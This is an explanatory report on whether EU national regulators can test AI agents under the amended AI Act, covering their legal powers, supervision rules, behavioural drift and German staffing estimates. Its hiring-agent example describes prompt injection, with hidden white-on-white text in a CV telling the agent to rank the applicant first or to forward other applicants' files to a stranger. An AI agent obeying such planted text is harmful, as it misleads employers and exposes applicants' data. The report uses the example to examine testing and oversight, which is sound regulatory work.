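# Can market regulators test the AI agents they oversee? Staff, tools and access at national authorities

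## Who oversees AI agents, and what it means to test one

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. It may open web pages, send email, query a database or make a payment, and a person need not approve each step. Companies now sell agents for customer service, accounting, programming and recruitment. The European Union's main law on such products is the AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026. Under the Act, national authorities do most of the checking of AI systems already on sale. Most of these authorities already regulated telephone networks, enforced data protection law or inspected consumer goods. It is an open question whether they can find out for themselves how an agent behaves, or can only read what its maker has written about it.

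### What goes into an agent

Most AI agents are built around a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task. This is usually a large language model, which on its own turns text into more text. A developer turns the model into an agent by adding instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The instructions are a standing text that sets out the job and its rules. Memory consists of notes or files that carry over from one step or job to the next. Permissions determine which accounts and data the tools can reach.

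The parts work in a loop. The model receives the instructions and the task, and produces a request, such as a web search for a name. Ordinary software carries out the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next request, and so on until it gives a final answer or hits a limit. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and a trace is the step-by-step record of the inputs, tool calls and outputs in a run.

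Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, name five traits that distinguish an agent from other AI: it breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. They treat tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model.

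An agent's behaviour therefore depends on the whole system, not just the model. Suppose a model tends to write tactless rejections. A recruiter may catch them if the agent can only save drafts, but if the agent has permission to send, two hundred applicants will already have received them.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its office. The business lost money, partly because the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. Months later, with newer models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as "CEO", the results in the office were much better. The same system then ran at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. This was not a controlled experiment, and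 because the models and tooling in Anthropic's office changed together, the case can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. But the move to the newspaper changed the surroundings and the people but not the system, and a test of the model alone would probably not have revealed the failures there.

EU law has no separate category for agents. In its Q&A *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an "AI system", so the existing rules for both apply, though it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues point out that when one firm builds an agent on another firm's model, the law sets separate duties for the model, which the Commission's AI Office supervises, and for the system built on it, which is mostly a matter for national authorities.

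The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count several linked components as one system if together they influence a decision about a person. The draft expressly extends this to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider could not escape the stricter rules by splitting its agent into harmless-looking modules. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

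### Checking products after they are on sale

A medicine cannot go on sale in the EU until a regulator has approved it. Makers can sell most other goods on their own responsibility, and public inspectors check some of them afterwards. This later checking is called market surveillance, which EU law defines as the activities and measures by which authorities ensure that products comply with the applicable rules and protect the public interest. According to *Market surveillance*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur (the German regulator of telecoms, energy, post and railways), an authority under the AI Act checks samples of AI products and technical documents such as declarations of conformity, follows up complaints, and imposes measures where it finds a breach. The authority sees only some of the products on the market, and which ones it sees often depends on who complained.

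Recital 156 in the AI Act's preamble applies the existing EU regime for product surveillance "in its entirety" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 156*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation" because events such as placing a product on the market trigger its duties (interviewed in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that states can approve independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess certain high-risk systems before they enter the market, while the market surveillance authority comes in afterwards. But Gardhouse and colleagues stress that outside assessment is needed only in limited circumstances. Otherwise, the provider decides its system's risk class, works out which duties apply and judges whether it has met them. The market surveillance authority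 may therefore be the first outsider to examine an agent closely, after customers have already started using it.

Sampling works better for kettles than for agents. An inspector who buys a kettle can assume that others from the same production line will behave like it, but a sample of an agent covers only one version, in one environment, at one time. The agent's provider can rewrite its instructions overnight, the model's supplier can replace the model, and the websites that the agent reads change without anyone telling the inspector.

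### Why the job went to generalists

A generalist authority covers many products or sectors and was not set up to evaluate AI. The Act doesn't require states to appoint one. Its preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 153*, lets them appoint "any kind of public entity" to suit their own organisation and needs, and they have mostly chosen existing bodies.

Member states have also been slow to name their authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and in March 2026 Marcelin found contact points for eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's public list. That list, in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, has communications regulators for Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovenia, a consumer rights centre for Latvia, the data protection commission for Luxembourg, the cybersecurity agency for Italy and a government minister for Ireland.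 Only Spain put forward an agency with AI supervision in its name. The Slovenian, Luxembourg and Spanish choices were still awaiting final adoption. Denmark had not designated its national supervisor by 6 August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A state may also split the work among many bodies by sector, so its contact point may be only one of several authorities. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* counts all of these bodies to reach its figure.

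A sensible argument for this arrangement is that AI is used in medical devices, machinery and radio equipment, which already have inspectors who know the products, firms and procedures. A new AI agency would have to learn all of that or share every case with the body that already knows it. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that Germany planned to use its existing structures for such products.

The argument is much weaker for the other half of the high-risk rules. A high-risk AI system is either a safety part of a regulated product or a system for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that no market surveillance structures existed for Annex III fields. No inspectorate had experience of taking recruitment software off the market and examining it, for example. The body given this task has general enforcement experience,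 and perhaps some knowledge of the sector, but no established way of examining the product. Marcelin also reports researchers' concern that such a decentralised system may lead to uneven enforcement across the EU.

### A hiring agent

Suppose a small European company sells a hiring agent. The company did not train the underlying model but pays a larger firm for access to it. An employer uploads two hundred CVs. The agent reads them, searches the web for more about each applicant, emails some of them to ask about gaps or missing certificates, and gives the recruiter a ranked list. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act's definitions. Under these, the small company is the provider because it sells the system under its own name, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work.

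This hiring agent would almost certainly be high-risk. The European Commission's draft examples for recruitment classify tools as high-risk if they rank candidates, search online platforms for them or run background checks. Tools that only acknowledge applications, file CVs in a searchable database or schedule interviews are exempt. The agent does both kinds of work, and because the draft guidelines require linked components to be assessed together, its exempt functions would not change its classification. The high-risk rules for hiring do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Of the technical standards meant to spell out those rules, only the one on quality management had appeared by then.

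A regulator would first want to know whether the agent discriminates, for example by ranking the same CV lower under a woman's name or a foreign one. Gardhouse and colleagues cite earlier research in which CV screening with language models disadvantaged candidates along gender and racial lines. An agent might also discriminate by searching more thoroughly for some applicants than for others, or by sending clarifying emails to only some of them.

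Hostile text can also mislead an agent. An applicant can hide an instruction to rank them first in a CV, in white letters on a white page. A human recruiter won't see it, but the model receives both the CV and its own instructions as text, and may follow the wrong one. The potential harm depends on what the agent is permitted to do. If it can send email and open other applicants' files, someone might use a hidden instruction to try to make it forward those files to a stranger.

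The regulator would also ask whether anyone can use the logs to reconstruct what the agent read, searched and sent before it ranked an applicant 140th, if she complains. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but a log of final scores would not be enough to resolve her complaint.

The last test is whether a person can stop the agent. Under Article 14 of the Act, a high-risk system must let its human overseers interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this fits agents, since some actions cannot be reversed and there may be no safe state to return to. For example, a recruiter who halts the hiring agent after it has sent ninety emails cannot undo them. They also find that the Act requires providers to design for oversight but does not clearly require deployers to put the measures into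 practice, so even if the button works in the provider's demonstration, no one at the employer may be ready to use it.

### Three depths of checking

An authority can look into these matters at three depths, and each answers a different kind of question.

A document check is a review of the provider's files, test reports and declarations without running the system. It can show whether the provider has done and recorded what the law requires, and whether its account is coherent. For the hiring agent, it would show whether anyone tested for bias by ethnic origin and whether the manual describes a way to halt a run. Documents are the right evidence for some questions, such as a system's risk class, which depends on its intended purpose as stated in the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's draft guidelines add that excluding high-risk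 uses in the terms of service will not help a provider whose marketing promotes them, and an official can establish this by reading both.

Reading the documents is not always easy, either. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert-led study in which nearly 40 percent of 106 AI uses could not be conclusively classified, although it dates from 2023, before the Act's text was final. More fundamentally, a document check covers only what the provider looked for and wrote down. If the company never tested a CV with hidden instructions, its file won't cover that case.

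In a behavioural test from outside, the tester runs the agent as a customer would and judges what it does. For example, an official opens an employer's account, uploads invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and compares the rankings and the emails. The official repeats the exercise many times because an agent may act differently on identical input. This can show what the agent does on the chosen tasks under the chosen conditions, and it can expose a failure that the provider missed or concealed. It is a poor way to find the cause. If one invented applicant keeps landing near the bottom, the agent may be marking down her surname, or its web search may be finding a namesake with a fraud conviction, and the ranked list looks the same either way.

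A behavioural test with traces and internal access would distinguish between the two explanations. The tester runs the same tasks but also receives the trace of every run, and can inspect the agent's instructions, permissions, logs and model version. This lets the tester work out how the agent arrived at a result, and so whether the fault is likely to recur and which part needs repair. Traces record which page the agent opened and what it did next, but they may not show why the model chose those steps. The small company can hand over its own instructions and logs, but not the inner workings of the model, which the larger firm controls.

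The Act sets a similar order of escalation. Under Article 74, as given in Hannes Snellman's *Recital 156*, an authority may obtain a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and testing, auditing and checks of the provider's documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

### What "able to test" means

To test an agent, an authority needs the legal right to run the test, people who can design it and interpret the results, the tools to run it, and access to the system. Any of these can be missing. An authority with the right to test the hiring agent but no staff who know how agents fail would try a few CVs and reach no conclusion. Skilled staff also need a test environment, which is an isolated copy or simulation of the websites and accounts that the agent uses. Without one, the agent would search for and email real people during the test. A well-equipped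 team may still find that the provider has given it a different version of the agent from the one employers use.

Public argument about the Act tends to confuse having legal powers with having the means to use them. When journalists asked in September 2026 whether advanced AI called for new safeguards, a Commission spokesperson answered that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agreed in an interview with Soares that the legal powers exist, but asked the Commission to give its AI Office the "political backing, resources, and technical expertise" to use them. Both were talking about the EU's central office and the largest models. The same distinction applies to a telecoms regulator with a complaint about a hiring agent, and whether the regulator has the means can depend on the depth of the check.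 An authority with two lawyers and the provider's file can carry out a document check but may have no means of running the agent.

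## What the law lets authorities demand and run

An authority's right to test an agent rests on two laws. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product inspection, gives every market surveillance authority a basic set of powers. The AI Act extends those powers to AI systems and adds some specific to AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026), which entered into force in July 2026, amended the AI Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of a large class of agents. A national authority's powers over an agent now depend on the date and on who built the underlying model.

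### Buying a sample under a false name

Article 14(4) of the general regulation, in the consolidated version from EUR-Lex (2024), lists the minimum powers each member state must give its authorities. Authorities can use several of these powers to check documents. They can demand specifications, data and other technical information about a product, wherever the company stores them, and can examine embedded software as far as needed to judge compliance. They can also ask about the supply chain and about other products with the same technical characteristics. The provider of a hiring agent would probably have to disclose whose model it uses and which of its other products share the same set-up.

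Officials can also inspect premises unannounced and open an investigation without waiting for a complaint. Under point (j) they can acquire samples, "including under a cover identity", inspect them and reverse-engineer them. If an inspector buys a phone charger in a shop this way, the maker cannot supply a specially prepared one. Article 74(1) of the AI Act makes "product" include AI systems. For an agent, the sample would naturally be a subscription, which an official could buy in the name of an invented employer. Article 74(5), in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 74*, allows authorities to use the sampling and inspection powers remotely.

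The power to buy products under a cover identity is the closest EU law comes to expressly letting national authorities run an agent from outside, and the provider does not have to cooperate or even know. Reverse-engineering a hosted agent is harder than taking apart a physical product such as a charger, because the agent stays on the provider's servers and the customer sees only its output. Terms of service may also forbid false accounts and automated probing. The statutory power probably overrides such terms, though the regulation doesn't mention the point.

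The general regulation leaves authorities a lot of discretion over whether to test. Article 11(3) requires documentary checks and, "where appropriate", physical and laboratory checks on adequate samples, with priorities set by risk. If a company presents a test report from an accredited body, the authority must take due account of it. Member states may make some powers conditional on a court's approval. Under Article 15, they may let authorities recover the cost of testing from the company, but only in cases of non-compliance, so an authority that tests an agent and finds nothing wrong pays for the work itself.

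A test in one country can still have effects in all 27. Authorities in other countries may use the evidence without further formal steps, and once one authority has decided that a product breaks the rules, the others must presume that it does unless their own investigation shows otherwise. Only a few authorities would need to be good at testing agents if the rest were willing to rely on them.

### What providers of high-risk systems must open up

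Article 74(12) of the AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, requiring providers to give authorities full access to the documentation and the data sets used to train, validate and test them. Where appropriate, this includes access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another.

This sentence lets authorities use an API to reach the documents and data sets, but does not give them a right to query the agent through it. In the case of the hiring agent, the small company may hold only its own test CVs and their results, because the larger firm holds the model's training data.

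Authorities can demand source code only as a last resort, and under Article 74(13) they must also give reasons for the request. This barrier probably matters less for agents than it seems, because the code that connects a model to its tools can be short, and much of the behaviour comes from the instructions and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The Article does not mention weights. A provider could argue that they are not source code, and an authority could reply that it can learn very little from the code without them.

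### When an authority has to act

So far these are powers that an authority may use. Three articles turn some of them into duties.

Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority then requires corrective action, informs the Commission and other member states if the problem crosses borders, and provisionally restricts or bans the system if the company does too little. An authority could try to meet the duty to evaluate just by reading the system's documentation.

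A recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), limits the procedure to three groups: high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that breach the transparency rules and present a risk. An accounting agent that pays the wrong supplier would probably fall outside all three. Nannini and colleagues find that related laws do not fill this gap. The general product safety law likely excludes software that is not part of a physical product, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers only the cybersecurity of such software.

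Article 80 covers providers who decide that their own systems are not high-risk. A system in an Annex III field such as hiring can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, and the provider makes that judgement. If the authority has reason to doubt the judgement, it must evaluate the classification. The provider has to keep its written assessment and hand it over on request. The 2026 amendment cut two items from what the provider must enter in the EU's public database. Running the agent would help the authority check the classification. For example, a morning's testing could show that an assistant described in its manual as a scheduling tool gives the first interview slots to the applicants it ranks highest.

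Article 77 gives a role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Since the amendment, they request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider where necessary. The amendment did not change the third paragraph, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* and applies when the documents are not enough to determine whether someone's rights were infringed. The body may then ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of the high-risk system, and the authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. A telecoms regulator that had never run an agent could receive such a request from an equality body and would have to find someone who could run one.

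### Which authority supervises which agent

Under Article 74, the inspectors who already oversee a product normally oversee its AI too. Financial supervisors oversee high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in direct connection with financial services. For policing, migration, justice and elections, member states must choose their data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence. Article 74 doesn't assign hiring systems to any of these authorities, so each state decides who oversees them.

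The amended Article 75(1) then removes a large group of systems from the oversight of national authorities. The AI Office has exclusive competence over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both. The same applies to systems that constitute a very large online platform or search engine, or that are integrated into one. Only the first rule has exceptions, which cover systems related to the regulated products in Annex I, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions themselves provide.

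| Agent | Who supervises its provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent built on another firm's model | National authority | Different providers for model and system |
| Hiring agent from the firm that made the model | AI Office | Same provider for both |
| Agent that is a safety part of a medical device | National product authority | Exception for Annex I products |
| Agent that helps to run a power grid | National authority | Exception for critical infrastructure |
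| Credit-scoring agent that a bank builds on its own model | National financial supervisor | Exception for financial institutions |
| Agent that drafts judgments for a court | Data protection authority or equivalent | Exception for the administration of justice |
| Agent integrated into a very large search engine | AI Office | Platform and search engine rule |

The AI Office's exclusive competence covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. Two authorities may therefore supervise the same hiring decision, with the AI Office responsible for the company that sold the agent and a national authority responsible for the employer that used it.

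The rule on search engines became more important on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that its 159.1 million search users are only part of its EU user base. The decision does not appear to separate search from the other functions, and they leave open whether the chat function will ever be designated separately.

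The designation changes little about how OpenAI's own agents are supervised under the AI Act, because OpenAI makes both the model and the system, so the AI Office would supervise them anyway. It could matter more for other companies. If the small European firm offered its hiring agent inside ChatGPT, the agent might count as "integrated" into a very large search engine, and supervision would then pass from the national authority to the AI Office. The regulation does not define how close the integration must be. Under its preamble, the AI Office would normally begin assessing such a system with the platform's own risk assessments and audits, which the platform company wrote or commissioned, though the office keeps its power to investigate.

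### Asking the AI Office for help

A national authority that suspects an infringement involving an agent under the AI Office's competence can send the Office a reasoned request under Article 75(2a). The request must name the company, describe the facts and the suspected infringement, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons". The authority therefore has to gather enough evidence to justify the request about a provider it does not supervise. The AI Office must reply within four months, but the reply only has to state whether it intends to use its powers or why it will not. Even if it agrees to act, an investigation may not begin until the four months are over, and by then the provider may have replaced the model.

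Article 75(3) applies only when a national authority is investigating a high-risk AI system and cannot get information about the system's underlying model. Once the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get that information, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. According to *Article 75* on compliance-ai-h.pages.dev, the AI Office must then, within 30 days, supply whatever information the Office considers relevant. The provision does not give the authority a right to run the model itself.

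The AI Office has a clearer power for its own cases. Article 75a(6) lets it order companies "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and to retain data the Office needs for its assessment (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75a*). No provision gives national authorities this power in the same words. The paragraph grants it "in addition to" the powers of a market surveillance authority, so a provider's lawyer could argue that an ordinary authority does not have it.

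Article 14(4) sets a minimum, so national law can add an express power to order access. Even without that power, a national authority can buy a subscription and demand technical data, which ought to include logs and instructions. For a test from outside, the difference between a national authority and the AI Office is therefore small. The difference matters when the tester needs the provider to do something, such as set up a separate copy of the agent, switch on full traces, or explain why a tool call failed. The AI Office can order access and explanations. A national authority may have to combine several general powers to get the same result, and a provider that wants to delay can dispute each of them.

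The AI Office and national authorities also differ in the sanctions they can impose. The AI Office can fine a company for ignoring an access order. To make a company submit to an investigation, it can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. National authorities' penalties depend on the rules their own states adopt. The AI Office may ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf within that authority's territory, and may appoint national experts to its own teams.

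### What a national authority can test in December 2026

Most of these powers already exist in law, but many of the duties they are meant to enforce do not yet apply. Under the amendment, those duties apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III fields, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment attributes the delay to the lack of standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

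The postponed part of the Act includes the rules that classify a system as high-risk. On a literal reading, the powers that apply only to high-risk systems therefore cover almost no systems before December 2027. These powers include access to data sets, access to source code and testing requested by an equality body. An authority could buy the hiring agent today and find that it ranks foreign names lower, but it could not order a correction under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The finding might still support a case under discrimination or data protection law.

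Two groups of rules do apply. The prohibitions in Article 5 have been in force since February 2025, and Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities "particularly relevant" to agents. The transparency duties in Article 50 include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. An authority could therefore check now whether applicants emailed by the hiring agent are told that software wrote the emails and will read their answers. It could do this with a few invented applicants and no technical skill.

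A prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026 is unusually well suited to behavioural testing. It covers systems, including agents with image tools, that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the ban without intending such output if the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An authority can hardly establish that a result is reproducible unless someone runs the system repeatedly. The preamble recognises that assessing compliance may involve red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and treats this as lawful for child abuse material where national law provides a defence.

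The start dates also create a lasting exemption. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before its start date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The preamble extends the exemption to every later unit of the same type and model, so a company that sells its first hiring agent in November 2027 could keep selling the unchanged design for years under the exemption. Replacing the underlying model would surely count as a significant change, since it can alter nearly everything the agent does, but a long series of small edits to the instructions is harder to judge. Before testing an older agent for bias, an authority might have to reconstruct the agent's version history to learn whether the rules apply.

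### What counts as failing

Once the high-risk duties start, four articles matter most for an agent's behaviour. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Article 12 requires logging, and Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

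None of them sets a pass mark. Article 9 requires testing, but against metrics and thresholds that the provider defines in advance. Suppose an official runs the hiring agent on 500 pairs of CVs and finds that a foreign name lowers an applicant's ranking by two places on average. The law does not settle whether that drop is a breach, or whether the provider may defend it by citing its own threshold of three places.

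Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. In early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, the quality management standard had completed public consultation. Six others, on risk management, logging and oversight, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data quality, and bias, were still confidential working drafts. The risk management draft alone had more than 400 requests for reconsideration. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026, but the European Parliamentary Research Service recorded that only the quality management standard had appeared by October.

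That standard deals with how a company organises its compliance work, which an official can largely check on paper. The standards that would help an official judge a bias test or an attack with hidden text are still missing, and they may not solve the problem when they arrive. Nannini and colleagues find that researchers have hardly any validated methods for evaluating agents' behaviour, particularly when several agents work together, so the standards have little to draw on. A poor standard could make enforcement harder, because a provider that followed it would benefit from the presumption of conformity.

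Some failures would breach Article 15 on any sensible reading, even without a standard to measure them against. One example is a hiring agent that emails other applicants' files to a stranger because of a hidden instruction in one CV. Nannini and colleagues also derive from that article a criterion that an inspector can apply without statistics. A written instruction not to delete files does not count as a security control, because the model may ignore it, so the tool itself must make deletion impossible. For the hiring agent, an official could check whether the software lets it open files from other recruitments, regardless of its instructions.

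The amended Act recognises in one place that agents may need specialist assessors. Its new Annex XIV lists the kinds of technology for which notified bodies can seek approval, including "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies that no other code covers. But biometric systems are the only Annex III field on the list, so no notified body would have examined the hiring agent before the authority did.

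### Can an agent that changes by itself comply?

Nannini and colleagues argue that some agents cannot meet these requirements because of behavioural drift, meaning change in what an agent does after its release. They count an agent choosing tools from a documented list as expected adaptation, which has no new legal consequences because the provider has already assessed it. If the agent updates its model with data from use, this may be a "substantial modification", the Act's term for an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. They find the hardest case to be an agent that nobody retrains but that builds up memory over many jobs, or combines its tools in ways the provider did not foresee.

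They reason that a provider assesses a certain range of behaviour before sale. If the provider later cannot tell random variation from a real shift, it does not know whether the agent is still within that range, so it cannot show that oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging remain adequate. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market, and call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk".

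That is wrong as a description of the law in force. The high-risk requirements did not yet apply when the paper appeared in April 2026, and the July amendment postponed them. The same paper states elsewhere that the requirements bind systems placed on the market "after the applicable dates". The argument has to be judged as a prediction about December 2027 and later, and even then the exemption for older designs will cover some agents.

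Substantial modification also fits drift badly. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that such a modification creates a legally "new" system that needs a new conformity assessment. If drift counted, the hiring agent an employer used in March could be a new system by June even though nobody had released an update. Nannini and colleagues concede that the test for software changes in EU product law was developed with separate updates in mind. A provider could argue that it changed nothing and that the agent only processed new CVs. That defence is reasonable for an agent that starts each recruitment afresh, but much weaker for one that keeps notes from earlier recruitments, because those notes are part of the system and have changed.

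Providers can also avoid much of the problem by design. The hiring agent could have a fixed list of tools, lose its memory after each recruitment and need a recruiter's approval before it sends an email. Its reasoning might still vary, but its range of possible actions would stay fixed. Nannini and colleagues propose keeping dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and monitoring its behaviour against the original assessment. They also cite a study by Rath which found that degradation in groups of agents is measurable, though current monitoring is poorly suited to detecting it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the word "untraceable", since it applies to agents whose providers keep no usable record of what changed. The paper does not establish how many such agents there are.

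The argument is good for those agents, and an authority could use it without settling on a theory of drift. It could pick a complaint from eight months ago and ask the provider which model, instructions, tools and stored notes the agent had on that day. If the provider cannot answer, its logging is in doubt under Article 12, even if the agent's behaviour has not drifted. The authority still has to build its own case, because the general regulation requires every decision to state its exact grounds, and a general suspicion that agents drift would not be enough.

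### The hiring agent before a national authority

Suppose a rejected applicant complains about the small company's hiring agent in spring 2028. The company licenses its model from an unrelated firm, so the AI Office does not have exclusive competence and the case goes to whichever national body handles employment. The high-risk duties apply if the agent went on sale after 2 December 2027 or its design has changed significantly since then.

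The authority would ask the company for its technical file, test results, instructions and logs. It could also question the employer, because the AI Act extends the inspection powers to deployers. Without telling either of them, it could buy a subscription under a cover identity and submit matched CVs, some with foreign names and some with hidden instructions. If an equality body was already involved and could not settle the matter from the documents, it could require the authority to organise a test.

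The model would be the difficult part. The amended Article 25(4) requires the company and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply, and breaching that duty can now lead to a fine. The authority could start with that contract. If the supplier still withheld something important, the authority could ask the AI Office for help, which could take up to 30 days to answer. The authority could ask for the hiring agent's source code only after testing and document checks had failed to settle the matter.

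Before ordering a correction or a withdrawal, the authority would normally have to give the company at least ten working days to respond. The company might use that time to release a new version and argue that the problem is gone. The authority would then need to repeat its tests on the new version, and it would need good enough records of the old one to show what had changed.

### The same job on a model provider's own agent

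Suppose the employer replaces the specialist product with a general-purpose agent, sold by the firm that made the agent's underlying model, and gives it the same two hundred CVs. The applicants face the same risks, but the AI Office is now the provider's only supervisor, because hiring is not among the exceptions. The national authority remains responsible for the employer and can ask how it used the agent and who checked the ranking. If the authority suspects that the agent is faulty, it has to send a reasoned request to Brussels and wait up to four months to learn whether anyone will investigate.

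It may also be unclear who the provider is. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents over many turns of conversation, considers an employee who uses such an agent to filter job applications. It concludes that someone must be the high-risk provider and assigns the duties to the firm behind the agent.

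That works if the firm never ruled out hiring. If it clearly did, and the employer used the agent for hiring anyway, Article 25 can make the employer the provider, because it has changed the system's intended purpose. The text then leaves it unclear who supervises the system. One firm still developed both the model and the system, which suggests that the AI Office does. But the new provider is an employer outside the model provider's group, and the preamble leaves such deployers to national authorities. The firm that built the agent would also have no duty under Article 25(2) to provide documentation or technical access, since it had specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. The national authority could then have a case against an employer that knows no more than the authority does about how the agent works.

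## What budgets and staffing records show

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to give its authorities adequate funds, equipment and staff. Enough staff must be permanently available, and together they must have an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights and safety risks. Every two years, each state must report to the Commission on its authorities' funding and staffing and assess whether they are adequate. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025.

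Article 70 doesn't require anyone to publish those reports, which would be the obvious place to find out who can test an AI agent. The Commission passes the information to the European AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives. The reports were due on the same day as the deadline for naming the authorities, which many states missed, so those states had little to report on. Public evidence comes mainly from draft laws, budget papers and ministers' answers to members of parliament. Germany's papers even give the number of minutes officials are expected to spend on each task.

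### Forty-three posts in Germany

In March 2026 the German government sent parliament a bill to make the Bundesnetzagentur the country's main authority under the AI Act. In the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the government estimates that the agency needs 33.2 specialist posts. Of these, 23 are in the higher service, the career grade that normally requires a master's degree, 7.7 are in the grade below it, and 2.5 are in the middle service. Another 9.8 posts cover support work such as personnel, procurement and the press office, for a total of 43. These are estimates of need and don't show how many posts the agency has filled.

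The bill also gives the working time for each task in minutes. For two smaller agencies, this works out to exactly 96,000 minutes (1,600 hours) a year per post. Dividing the Bundesnetzagentur's minutes by 96,000 gives the breakdown of posts below. The results add up to about 43, so each line seems to include a share of the support staff.

| Task at the Bundesnetzagentur | Posts, rounded | What the staff would do |
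|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 17.8 | Check AI systems and act on breaches |
| Complaints | 5.8 | Receive complaints and forward them to the competent authority |
| Tests of high-risk systems in real conditions | 5.8 | Review and approve providers' test plans |
| Coordination and competence centre | 4.0 | Advise and coordinate other authorities |
| Regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial scheme for companies) | 3.3 | Supervise and cooperate with participants |
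| Support for innovation | 1.9 | Provide information, training and events |
| Central contact point | 1.8 | Deal with the EU and the public |
| Fines | 1.7 | Run penalty proceedings |
| Notified bodies | 1.0 | Assess and monitor the bodies that certify products |

No line gives the agency its own testing team. The third task covers tests run by providers, who must submit a plan for the agency's approval if they want to try out a high-risk system in real conditions. This task takes almost six posts, about a third as many as market surveillance.

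Any agency staff who test a hiring agent on invented CVs will have to come from the 17.8 market surveillance posts. Those posts must also cover prohibited practices, transparency duties and most of the other Annex III fields. The government describes their work only as the specialist tasks of market surveillance. The agency's managers could form a small test team from these posts, but the estimate doesn't require them to.

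### What the money is for

The Bundestag bill gives the Bundesnetzagentur a one-off €3 million to set up an IT system for market surveillance, then €4.1 million a year to run it, train staff in AI and build professional networks. The sandbox gets €2.2 million a year, on the assumption that it offers companies regulatory guidance without technical infrastructure or data. Together, the two annual sums make up all of the agency's €6.3 million in running material costs.

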